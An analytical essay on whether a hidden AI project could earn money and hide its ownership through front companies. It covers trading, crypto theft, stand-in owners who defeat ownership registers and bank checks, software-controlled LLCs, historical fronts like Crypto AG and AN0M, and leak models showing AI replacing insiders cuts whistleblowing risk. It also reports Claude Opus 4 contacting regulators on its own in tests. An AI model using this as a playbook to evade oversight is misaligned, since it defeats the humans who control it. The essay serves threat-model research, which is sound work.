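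Many small trades would attract less attention than one large bet. Doherty and colleagues report that Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, partly through its stake in Situational Awareness, but that one of its partners wrote that its short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever". A hidden AI would do best at short-term trading, though established firms already spend heavily on it and the opportunities may be small and brief.

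Trading profits have already helped to pay for a leading AI developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. This happened openly, so it is evidence that trading can fund AI development, but not that a project could keep such funding secret.

### Digital currency

Both Sable and Clippy steal cryptocurrency. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that AI agents in a simulated test could exploit flaws in some smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital currency. Theft could bring in a large sum quickly, but the victims would also notice it quickly. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) explains that anyone can see the amounts and addresses in a cryptocurrency transaction, though not the names behind them. The thief would also have to turn the money into something it could spend, often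 through an exchange that can check identities and stop payments.

An AI has also made money from digital currency without stealing any. Somebody gave an agent called Terminal of Truths some of a novelty token, GOAT, and the agent promoted it until its holding was worth more than $1 million on paper. Selling that much of the token would have pushed the price down. The agent's fame as an AI probably also helped, and a hidden AI couldn't use such fame.

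### What the income might add up to

The table gives rough yearly income for a hidden AI operating in late 2026. Where income depends on the number of accounts or machines, the table assumes 1,000, because a project could plausibly run that many and the result is easy to scale. Ten thousand accounts would earn ten times as much but require ten times as many identities. The amounts for piecework, freelance work and trading leave out the cost of computing and staff.

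Christiano doubted that even a team with a billion-dollar budget could outcompete the rest of the world. On these figures, only trading would earn a project close to a billion dollars a year. The other sources of income could pay for a small team and some rented computers, which might be enough for an AI whose only goal was to keep itself running.

| Source | Measured | Assumed | Possible yearly income |
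|---|---|---|---|
| Online piecework | Median pay of about $2 an hour (Hara and colleagues) | 1,000 accounts, each working eight hours every day | $6 million |
| Freelance projects | Average earnings of $23,364 among experienced freelancers (Mazeika and colleagues) | 1,000 accounts that each earn this much in one year; clients accept the AI's work | $23 million |
| Vending machines | Average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in a simulation (Vending Times) | 1,000 real machines that do as well | $11 million, or $63 million at Andon Labs' estimate for a skilled person |
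| Shops and cafés | Losses in San Francisco and Stockholm | A better AI could make them profitable | Unknown |
| Trading | $39.6 billion in revenue at Jane Street in 2025 (Doherty and colleagues) | A hidden fund earns 1 percent as much | $400 million |
| Promoting a digital token | One holding worth over $1 million on paper (Marino and Juels) | None | No steady income |
| Theft of digital currency | Success in simulated tests | None | No steady income |

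## Would company and banking rules reveal the owner?

Every front company has to give a person's name to the bank and the tax office, and often to a company register. Once it is large, it may also have to name its owner to competition authorities. These rules would easily reveal an owner who filled in the forms truthfully, but they work much less well against one who gives somebody else's name, because most of these offices can't easily tell whether the person named is the real owner. The offices also rarely compare files.

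The table shows what a growing group of firms has to disclose in the United States, Britain and the European Union in late 2026.

| Disclosure | What triggers it | Who sees it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Founding a company | Mostly the public | Registry staff check the form; many US states never ask who owns the company |
| Beneficial ownership register | Usually a stake of about 25 percent, or control by other means | Anyone in Britain; authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest in the EU; mainly law enforcement in the US | Britain checks identities; EU countries have varying checks |
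| Bank identity check | Opening an account | The bank, and authorities that ask | The bank checks that the named person exists |
| Suspicious activity report | A bank suspects a crime | The national financial intelligence unit and police | Investigators follow up some reports |
| Tax return | Each tax year | The tax authority | Inspectors examine a small share |
| Audit | A company's size, a stock market listing or a lender's demand | Owners and lenders; often the public in Europe | An outside accountant |
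| Large shareholding | More than 5 percent of a listed company in the US; 3 percent in Britain; 5 percent or less in the EU | The public | Regulators, mostly after publication |
| Merger review | The size of the deal or of the firms | Competition authorities | Officials who can demand documents |
| Foreign investment review | A foreign buyer and a sensitive business | The government | Security and economic officials |

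Tax offices may see the most, since an owner who filed truthfully would report income from every firm. But inspectors mostly look for unpaid tax. If the stand-ins declare the profits as their own and pay in full, inspectors have little reason to ask who really gets the money.

An auditor may get closer to identifying the owner. British accounting standards require a company to name whoever ultimately controls it. Auditors also look for deals between companies with the same owner, but they rely partly on what the managers tell them. American law doesn't require most private companies to have an audit, though lenders often require one.

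### The United States abandons most of its register

In 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. The list was for law enforcement and was never open to the public. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. The Treasury announced a final rule in August 2026 that makes the exemption permanent (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). According to Randall's *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (2026), 99.9 percent of companies are now exempt.

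Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state still have to report their owners, except those who are US persons, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The register therefore no longer covers American owners, whether the company is American or foreign. FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected about Americans.

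The Treasury argues that the rule spares millions of law-abiding business owners some paperwork without harming national security. In October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn it. Oregon, which leads the case, says the Act helps police and prosecutors catch money launderers (Nguyen, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*). According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, the states also want the court to stop the deletion, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun. The Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges to the Act itself (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*), so reporting could return if the states win.

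Even the original Act would have missed many successful front companies. It exempted any firm with an American office, more than 20 full-time employees in the country and over $5 million a year in American sales, because Congress was mainly worried about shell companies. A film studio like the Omegas' would have qualified within weeks. The Act would have been more useful against shell companies holding the studio's shares, but the new rule exempts those too.

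### Registers in Europe and Britain

The EU used to require its member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this requirement as a serious interference with privacy and data protection, and several countries closed their registers to the public within days.

A 2024 EU directive reopens the registers of beneficial owners to people with a legitimate interest. It presumes that journalists, academics and campaign groups working on money laundering have one, and member states had until July 2026 to write the access rules into national law. Most of the EU's other new anti-money-laundering rules apply from July 2027. They will make the definition of a beneficial owner more uniform, with a threshold of 25 percent, and give the bodies that run the registers more power to check what companies report. A reporter who already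 suspects a company can therefore ask who owns it, but will get a stand-in's name if that is what the company reported.

Companies House, the British government's company registry, publishes the names of people who hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, or who control it in some other way. Anyone can download the list and look for names that recur. But for years nobody checked the entries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions a beneficial owner called Mr Jesus Christ, with "Heaven" as his country of residence, and another called Mr XXXXXX.

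Since November 2025, new directors and owners have had to prove their identity, and existing ones had about a year to do the same. This should make it harder to register under a made-up name. A real person who holds shares for somebody else would still pass, because the check doesn't establish whether that person owns the company.

### Asking for a shell company by email

Laws like these depend on the people who apply them. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested what those people do in practice for *Global Shell Games*, the report behind their 2014 book of the same name. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to businesses that set up companies for clients, reaching 3,773 of them in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the customer would have to provide. FATF's rules require authorities to be able to trace a company to its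 real owner, so in practice these businesses usually have to collect identification.

The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the neutral version, the customer was a consultant from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In another, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, the consultant had links to a country associated with terrorism and worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia. Because the versions were assigned at random, differences in the replies should reflect the customer rather than the kind of business that received each email.

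The businesses didn't ask for proper identification in 48 percent of their replies, and in 22 percent they asked for none at all. The other 52 percent includes refusals as well as requests for proper identification. In the 2022 paper by Findley and colleagues, businesses asked for certified identification in only about a quarter of replies and turned the customer away in slightly more than a quarter.

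Surprisingly, untraceable companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 businesses in tax havens to get one offer that required no identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. The United States did especially badly. In the main US sample, 41.5 percent of the businesses that replied asked for no documents, and only 10 of the 1,722 approached asked for certified ones.

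A chapter of the book *Global Shell Games* attributes this to an international campaign against tax havens that began in the late 1990s. Rich countries pushed the havens to adopt strict rules but were slower to enforce them at home. The 2022 paper finds some support for this, since countries with stricter rules on paper in 2010 also tended to do better in the experiment. But the relationship is fairly loose. The written rules statistically account for only about 17 percent of the variation between countries, and the United States did much worse than its laws would suggest.

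Customers who posed an obvious corruption risk could get an untraceable company almost as easily as other customers, but those who posed a terrorism risk found it harder. Reminding businesses of the international rules had little effect. In the United States, however, mentioning the tax authority reduced offers without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. American businesses seem to respond more to a familiar enforcement agency than to a rule.

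About half of the international emails and more than three-quarters of the American ones got no reply. If some businesses ignored the emails because the customer looked suspicious, the rules work better than the replies suggest. To test this, the researchers sent the businesses that hadn't replied a harmless email asking whether they were still taking customers. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of the failures to reply had little to do with risk.

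In 2020 and 2021, the researchers repeated the experiment with about 5,400 emails. Offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds covered different businesses, so these changes aren't good evidence that identity checks got weaker. But the results show no clear improvement, even though many governments had tightened their rules over the previous decade.

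### Asking for a bank account

A front company also needs a bank account. For their next study, described in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) legally founded a dozen companies around the world and asked about 5,000 banks for accounts. This time everything in the standard email was true, partly because lying to a bank can be a crime. The countries where they founded the companies suggested different levels of risk, and they varied the revenue they mentioned. The 116 scholars they asked to predict the results expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

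The banks replied to 22.7 percent of 15,563 emails. In the 2021 draft, the researchers called them "remarkably insensitive to risk", but the abstract of the published version, in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, describes banks as moderately responsive to risk, with small effects, and not responsive to reward. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) still conclude in *Banking bad?* that the rules don't work, because banks are supposed to examine risky customers much more closely than safe ones. They suggest that banks follow fixed routines and leave their staff little room for judgement.

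The study also reveals a more basic problem with identity checks, which is that a bank may check the wrong person. Each email came from a research assistant who represented the company but didn't own it. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), about a third of the replies that asked for identification didn't specify that it had to be the owner's. A bank that accepts the assistant's passport still doesn't know who owns the company. Findley and colleagues point out that a bank has to establish both who somebody is and whether that person owns the company.

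American banking rules don't always reveal a company's owner. A bank must ask a new corporate customer to name anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it and one person who runs it. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it can generally take the customer's word about who the owners are unless it has reason to doubt it. Randall adds that financial advisers now know less about their clients because so few companies report their owners to the government.

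### Why a large company is a harder case

These experiments show that somebody could often get an offer of an untraceable company, or start opening a bank account, without much scrutiny. They provide little evidence about whether the owner of a large business could stay hidden for years. The researchers didn't buy any companies in the first study, so an offer made by email might still have fallen through. In the bank study, the highest revenue they mentioned was $30 million over five years, or $6 million a year, which the Omegas' film company passes in its first month.

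People who deal with a bigger company have more to lose if they misjudge it. A bank that lends it $200 million wants to know who will repay the loan, and a major supplier may ask the same question before giving it credit. Insurers and potential buyers would also investigate the company. No randomized experiment has tested how well lenders check billion-dollar companies.

Banks also monitor accounts after opening them. If a transaction looks suspicious, an American bank reports it to FinCEN and must not tell the customer. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year, or more than 12,000 a day, so investigators can't look closely at each one. Banks mostly look for signs of crime, such as money that moves around for no business reason. A front that sells real cartoons to real customers wouldn't necessarily show any of these signs. Thirty supposedly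 unrelated firms that all paid for the same data centre would look stranger, but a bank would need to see enough of their accounts to notice.

### One owner, three purchases

Suppose an American secretly behind an AI project uses three companies to buy a private American manufacturer for $2 billion, 6 percent of a listed American company for $300 million, and a broadcaster in an EU country for $500 million.

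| Rule | Private manufacturer | 6 percent stake | Broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial ownership register | No report to FinCEN if the firm and the company that buys it are American | No report to FinCEN on the same condition | Yes, in the national register |
| Public notice of a large shareholding | No | Yes, normally within five business days | No, if it is not listed |
| Merger review | Yes; the US threshold is about $134 million | Perhaps; a purely passive stake of up to 10 percent is exempt | Probably, depending on the firms' revenue |
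| Foreign investment review | No, because the buyer is American | No, for the same reason | Probably, because the buyer is from outside the EU |
| Bank and tax checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The broadcaster would also have to deal with media ownership rules.

If the owner is truthful, merger review comes closest to linking the purchases. The American filing must name the person or company at the top of the buyer's group. European authorities count the revenue of every business the buyer controls, so the manufacturer's sales would appear in the broadcaster's file. The 6 percent stake doesn't give control and might not appear in either filing, but the public could find the owner's name in the shareholding notice. A journalist with access to the broadcaster's register entry could then match it to the name in the notice. Merger filings are confidential, so the manufacturer would be the hardest of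 the three to connect from outside.

If each company names a different stand-in, the competition authorities, the stock market regulator and the European register would each receive a different name, with no apparent link between them. None of these rules requires anyone to compare the filings and check whether the stand-ins work for the same person. Merger officials could demand more documents, but they usually do so because they fear a loss of competition. A manufacturer and a broadcaster don't compete, so officials would have little reason to demand more unless somebody already knew about a common plan.

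The size of the purchases might be harder to explain than the names. The purchases cost $2.8 billion in total, which a hidden trading fund might take seven years to earn at $400 million a year. A buyer who wants to influence the company normally has to state the source of the money in the shareholding notice, and banks and investment officials may ask about it too. A cousin with no history of wealth would struggle to explain $300 million. A rich investor would find it easier, but would have a reputation to protect and be expensive to recruit.

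The stand-ins would also be signing false statements to government agencies. Even if nobody checks these at the time, a prosecutor can use them years later to pressure the person who signed.

### Companies controlled by software

All these rules depend on there being a human owner to find. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might allow a company to have none. A person would found a limited liability company, or LLC, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides, and then give up membership. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the founding agreement could override this. The program would then control a company that can own property, make contracts and sue, although the law doesn't treat the program as a person.

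In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that software could control a company with no people in charge, and thought this dangerous. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, because there would be nobody in charge to deter with the threat of punishment. A company could also hide that software controlled it while it did business and built up wealth. LoPucki doubted that any one government could prevent this, since companies can move to places with looser rules and governments compete to attract them.

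He also argued that governments, especially American ones, often don't know who controls the companies they register. The Corporate Transparency Act partly addressed this by requiring companies to name people with substantial control as well as large shareholders. FinCEN has since exempted American companies, which largely restores the situation he was worried about.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes, and that courts shouldn't stretch rules for small businesses to give machines most of the powers of a legal person. Bayern has defended his reading and offered other versions, including one in which two companies own each other. No court seems to have settled the question. Since 2021, Wyoming law has let some LLCs hand their management to software, though these companies still have members.

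A hidden AI might not need Bayern's arrangement. If one person agrees to own a company and follow the AI's instructions, the company is legally ordinary. The arrangement would mainly protect the AI against that person, who could otherwise sell the company, go to the police, or die and leave it to an heir. But it would also make the company conspicuous, because a bank asking who is in charge wouldn't get a satisfactory answer. British companies can't use it, because the law requires at least one human director, who now has to prove their identity.

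## How long have real front companies stayed secret?

Most offices that ask who owns a company will accept a stand-in's name, so owners who hide well are more likely to be exposed by talkative employees, reporters, lawsuits or their own mistakes than by official checks. A few well-documented fronts give some idea of how long exposure takes. Intelligence agencies owned the cipher company Crypto AG, and the FBI ran the phone company AN0M. Disney and a firm called Flannery Associates secretly bought land, and North Korea places thousands of programmers in remote jobs under other people's names. None of these owners was hiding an AI, but the North Korean programmers do much the same work that a hidden AI might do for money.

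### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, which trusted it partly because Switzerland is neutral. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought it through a law firm in Liechtenstein. They made sure they could break the codes of many of the machines it sold. More than 120 governments bought the company's machines over the decades. At the peak, the machines accounted for at least 40 percent of what the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, decrypted by machine, and for about 90 percent of the BND's diplomatic reporting.

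Crypto AG had about 250 employees by the mid-1970s, and hardly any of them knew who owned it. At first, only one board member knew. Engineers came closest to working it out, because they could see that the company's encryption machines were weaker than they needed to be. One of them, Peter Frutiger, fixed the weaknesses in machines that Syria had bought. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages, and the company dismissed him in 1977.

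In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, as a suspected spy and held him for nine months. He did not know that the CIA and the BND secretly owned the company. Crypto AG paid for his release and then dismissed him, and he told journalists what he had come to suspect. The Baltimore Sun published an investigation in 1995. Several governments suspended their contracts, but Iran soon went back to buying the machines. The BND had sold its share in about 1993, and the CIA continued as sole owner until about 2018.

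Proof came in February 2020, when the Washington Post and two European broadcasters obtained an internal CIA history of the operation. The owners had stayed hidden for 50 years, though outsiders had good reason to be suspicious for the last 28. The CIA had got rid of the company before the proof appeared.

Other governments kept the secret too. Intelligence services in Denmark, France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden formed an alliance called Maximator in 1976, and also read messages that other countries had encrypted on weakened Crypto AG machines. The public didn't learn that Maximator existed until 2020.

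### Disney and Flannery Associates

A developer who needs land from many neighbouring owners has a reason to hide, because each owner can hold out for more money after learning that somebody rich needs the whole area.

In 1964 and 1965 Disney bought about 27,000 acres near Orlando, Florida, through companies with names like the Latin-American Development and Management Corporation. It paid about $5 million, or roughly $185 an acre. Land sales are public, so by the spring of 1965 local newspapers were reporting on a mystery buyer. People guessed it was Ford, an aircraft manufacturer or Howard Hughes. In October, Emily Bavar of the Orlando Sentinel asked Walt Disney at a press event in California whether his company was the buyer. He denied it, but he knew so much about central Florida that she didn't believe him. The newspaper named Disney within days, and the governor confirmed it. The secret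 had lasted about a year and a half, long enough for Disney to buy most of the land it wanted.

Flannery Associates did the same thing on a larger scale. From 2018 it bought more than 50,000 acres of farmland in Solano County, northeast of San Francisco, for about $900 million. Its backers wanted to build a city there. Some of the land surrounds an Air Force base, so people worried that the buyer might be Chinese. By July 2023 an Air Force office had been investigating for about eight months, and two members of Congress had asked the FBI and the government's foreign investment committee to investigate.

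Flannery had also drawn attention to itself that year by suing a group of landowners for $510 million, claiming they had conspired to raise prices. In August the New York Times named the investors, who included the venture capitalist Michael Moritz and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman. They weren't Chinese, and 97 percent of the money came from the United States. The secrecy probably saved Flannery money on the land, but it angered the people whose votes it needed. In 2024 it withdrew its proposal for the city from the county ballot after polls showed weak support.

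### AN0M

The FBI and the Australian police secretly ran AN0M, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and received a copy of every message. The first phones went out in October 2018, and eventually about 12,000 were in use in more than 100 countries. The distributors were criminals themselves and didn't know they were working for the police. An anonymous blogger examined one of the phones in March 2021 and called it a scam, but the warning seems to have had little effect.

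The police kept their role in AN0M secret for two years and eight months, even though its customers had good reason to suspect them and some would have killed an informer. The customers trusted the phones because other criminals had recommended them. By June 2021, police in 16 countries were involved. The police ended the operation that month so that they could make arrests, and made more than 1,100. Because they chose to end it, we don't know how long AN0M could have lasted.

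### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea places programmers with foreign companies, although UN resolutions forbid other countries to employ them. They work from China, Russia and a few other countries, or from North Korea itself. The eleven governments in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimate in *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) that these workers earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024, or roughly $1 million to $2.2 million a day. A real hidden workforce has therefore earned as much online as the Omegas' invented workers, although its jobs paid much better and it had a government behind it.

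The official figures don't fit together very well. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counts 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad and 450 to 1,200 at home in early 2025, and puts average earnings at about $10,000 a month. That comes to $174 million to $384 million a year, and even the high end barely reaches the bottom of the estimate for 2024. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the 2024 total at nearly $800 million, the top of the range. Even with the monitors' highest count of 3,200 workers, each would have to earn nearly $250,000 a year to reach that total. However, the monitors call their count conservative, a UN panel estimated in 2023 that 3,000 to 10,000 workers were abroad, and a few workers earn as much as $100,000 a month.

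The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one group that operated from about 2021 until October 2024. It used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, and earned over $5 million. Two men in New Jersey set up shell companies to receive the pay, and they and others kept the employers' laptops at home so that the workers would appear to be in the United States. Six American helpers together received nearly $700,000, about 14 percent of the revenue. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the two men had been sentenced to nine years and almost eight years in prison.

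That group earned roughly $1.4 million a year. If the others were similar, North Korea would need about 250 of them to reach even the low estimate of $350 million. Some groups probably earn far more, but investigators have likely found only a small part of the scheme.

US authorities keep uncovering schemes that help North Koreans work for American companies. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions across 16 states, in which authorities seized 29 financial accounts and about 200 computers. In November 2025 it announced that five people in the United States and Ukraine had pleaded guilty to helping such schemes. In September 2026 federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices (Greig 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). The following month prosecutors charged 14 people (Reddy 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North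 Koreans working for American IT firms*). They accuse two of them, both Americans, of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026. If the charges are right, their scheme stayed hidden for about seven years.

At the end of October, the US Treasury sanctioned Russians and North Koreans whom it accuses of laundering the IT workers' pay. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the North Korean companies had helped workers use AI to get hired.

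North Korean animators, like the country's programmers, have posed as people from other countries to get work. They worked on projects for HBO Max, Amazon and several Japanese studios, apparently without the studios noticing. Analysts at 38 North, a website that studies North Korea, found out by looking through files on one of the animators' servers, which had been set up incorrectly. Tegmark's Omegas invent animation suppliers in India and Siberia to hide an AI, whereas these suppliers were real and hid their nationality.

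American agencies published a warning about the whole scheme in May 2022, so North Korea's role has been public for years. The scheme still earns hundreds of millions of dollars, because employers who have read the warning still have to work out which of their programmers are North Korean. Closing one group also doesn't expose the others. A secret AI project that divided its work among many unconnected fronts might survive exposure in the same way, if nobody could reach the people or machines at the centre.

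### What ended the secrecy

| Front | How long the owner stayed hidden | Size | Who knew | What ended the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 50 years | About 250 staff in the 1970s; more than 120 governments as customers | A few managers, and officials in several intelligence services | Journalists with a leaked CIA history |
| Disney in Florida | About 18 months | About 27,000 acres for $5 million | A small group of executives, lawyers and agents | A newspaper reporter |
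| Flannery Associates | About 5 years | More than 50,000 acres for $900 million | At least nine investors, plus staff and advisers | Journalists, after official inquiries and a lawsuit |
| AN0M | 2 years and 8 months | About 12,000 phones | Police in 16 countries by the end | The police, by choice |
| North Korean group with helpers in New Jersey | About 3 years | More than 100 employers; $5 million | At least six American helpers knew part of it | Federal investigators |
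| North Korean group in the October 2026 charges | About 7 years, according to prosecutors | About 70 employers; $3 million | Unknown | Federal investigators |

People were usually suspicious long before anyone had proof, and their first guesses were often wrong. People in Orlando suspected Howard Hughes, and people in Solano County suspected China. Wrong guesses can protect a front for a while, but the fear of China also drew investigators who would not have looked into a California developer.

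Journalists identified the owner in three of the six cases. They needed an insider's documents to prove who owned Crypto AG, but Bavar needed only one conversation with Walt Disney. Competitors seem to have done little to expose these fronts. Most of the fronts took little business from anyone who could have investigated them, whereas a secret AI project's fronts might take a lot.

Larger front companies weren't obviously exposed sooner. Flannery spent 180 times as much as Disney, without adjusting for inflation, and stayed hidden about three times as long. Crypto AG kept its secret longest, despite having customers all over the world. But six cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and the owners also had different goals. Disney needed to hide only until it had bought the land, while the CIA wanted to read messages indefinitely and had a government's resources to protect the secret.

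The sample leaves out every front that nobody has exposed, as do the cases that FATF and the Egmont Group collected. This makes fronts look easier to expose than they are. The sample also leaves out most fronts that failed in their first month, because few people write about them. That makes fronts look harder to expose than they are, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Grimes's model of how fast secrets leak

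Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He was mainly interested in conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings. His model assumes that each person who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in any year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If N people know, the chance L that the secret is out after t years is:

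L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year, and the model uses it as the yearly rate of leaks.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available; and the FBI laboratory's use of unreliable forensic tests. He assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. For PRISM he used 30,000 insiders and six years, which gives a p of about 4.09 in a million per year. Tuskegee gives nearly the same figure, and the FBI laboratory, with 500 people and six years, gives one about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest figure so that his results would favour the conspirators.

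The table gives the risk of exposure within one year at his lowest and highest rates.

| People who know | Yearly risk at the lowest rate | Yearly risk at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.4 percent | 20 percent |
| 50,000 | 17 percent | 63 percent |

Grimes calculates that, at the lowest leak rate, a group of about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5 percent chance of exposure. For 50 years, the limit is about 250 people. If a secret AI project had 50 insiders, the chance that one of them would expose it in any one year would be only about 1.2 percent, even at the highest leak rate.

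The bottom right figure in the table shows a mistake in the formula. Because φ can't be more than 1, the yearly risk can't exceed 63 percent, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret, and the model never gives less than three years for a secret to become 95 percent likely to be out. The mistake makes little difference for small groups, which include most secret projects, but it makes the results for very large conspiracies hard to take literally.

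The estimate of p is a bigger problem. Grimes based it on three secrets, which he chose because they had come out. If most secrets never come out, the true p could be lower than any of his figures. He acknowledges this, but thinks his other assumptions probably more than make up for it. For example, he counted the NSA's entire staff as insiders, although far fewer people would have known about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a p a hundred times higher. His estimate could therefore be much too high or much too low. Depending on the true p, a secret kept by 1,000 people should last for decades or probably won't last five years.

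The model also treats all insiders alike. A founder who owns a third of the company has much less reason to talk than an engineer who has just lost an argument about safety. Insiders also influence each other, and a colleague may find it easier to confirm a story after someone else has gone to the press. Grimes suggests that a model of individual people with different motives might capture both effects better.

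Crypto AG also contradicts the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Bühler's case and the Baltimore Sun's reporting made public what was wrong with the machines, but the company stayed in business for another two decades. A leak exposes a secret only if people believe it and act on it. Grimes's model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which ended the Disney and Flannery secrets and most of the North Korean ones. For an ordinary front company, his figures are at best an estimate of one part of the risk.

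### Would AI mean fewer insiders?

A front company doesn't need AI to deceive its staff about who they work for. Most of Crypto AG's employees thought they worked for an ordinary Swiss firm, and AN0M's distributors thought they worked for other criminals. According to the FBI advisory that Greig describes, North Koreans now sometimes take a job at a Western company and pay freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. These freelancers may not know who is paying them.

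AI could make more difference to the people at the centre, who have to know at least part of the secret to do their jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a project with sufficiently advanced AI could develop weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle, and that a chief executive could have an AI workforce build secret loyalties into the next generation of AI "without any humans knowing". The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts, so the argument doesn't apply to today's models. But it fits the history of Crypto AG, where the unwitting employees who worked out the secret tended to be engineers such as Frutiger, whom the company wouldn't have needed if an AI had designed its machines.

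Grimes's model gives a rough estimate of how much replacing insiders with AI could reduce the risk of a leak. A general version of the formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* adds up the risk as the number of insiders changes. Suppose 1,000 people know about an AI project in its first year, and only 50 in each of the next nine because AI has replaced the rest. At the lowest leak rate, the risk of a leak over the ten years is 0.6 percent, compared with 4 percent if all 1,000 had stayed. At the highest rate, it is 28 percent instead of 89 percent.

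This calculation stops counting the 950 people once they leave, although they still know the secret and may be angry about losing their jobs. Grimes himself expects that removing insiders quickly would alarm the others and make leaks more likely. A project would therefore gain much more from never hiring the 950 people than from replacing them. This favours a small team that starts late, when AI can already do most of the work, over a large AI company that goes secret halfway through.

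An AI that replaces an employee might also report its employer. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in scenarios with invented evidence of fraud. When the model had access to email and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes wrote to regulators or journalists. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train their systems to refuse to help anyone stage a coup or build secret loyalties into AI. A secret project could leave out this training if it developed its own AI, but it would have more trouble with a stolen or rented model. A written history finally exposed Crypto AG, and AI agents tend to keep extensive written records of what they do, which one person with access could copy in full.

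### Leaks from AI companies, and the law

The people who build AI today are not good at keeping quiet. Mills had more than two dozen sources for her report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if 10,000 people knew about those models, about one in 400 talked to her, which is nearly 600 times Grimes's lowest yearly rate. The comparison is not entirely fair, because these companies weren't trying to hide that they had better models the way the CIA hid Crypto AG, and some of the sources may have had permission to talk. Still, a rate anywhere near this would be disastrous for a secret project, since two or three of every 1,000 insiders would talk each year.

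AI researchers also have an unusual motive to speak out, since many of them think their own work could be extremely dangerous. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in the New York Times criticising its advertising plans. None of them revealed a hidden project, so their departures are better evidence that researchers will make personal sacrifices to speak out than that they will reveal closely held secrets. A secret project could choose people who are less likely to object, as the Omegas' chief executive does, but it would then have fewer good researchers to choose from.

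The law protects some people who come forward and pays others. Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees who work on managing the most serious risks at the leading AI developers, if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The U.S. Treasury offers rewards for information about sanctions violations when the resulting penalties exceed $1 million. According to the Justice Department, the State Department has offered up to $5 million for information about the finances of people like the New Jersey defendants who are still at large.

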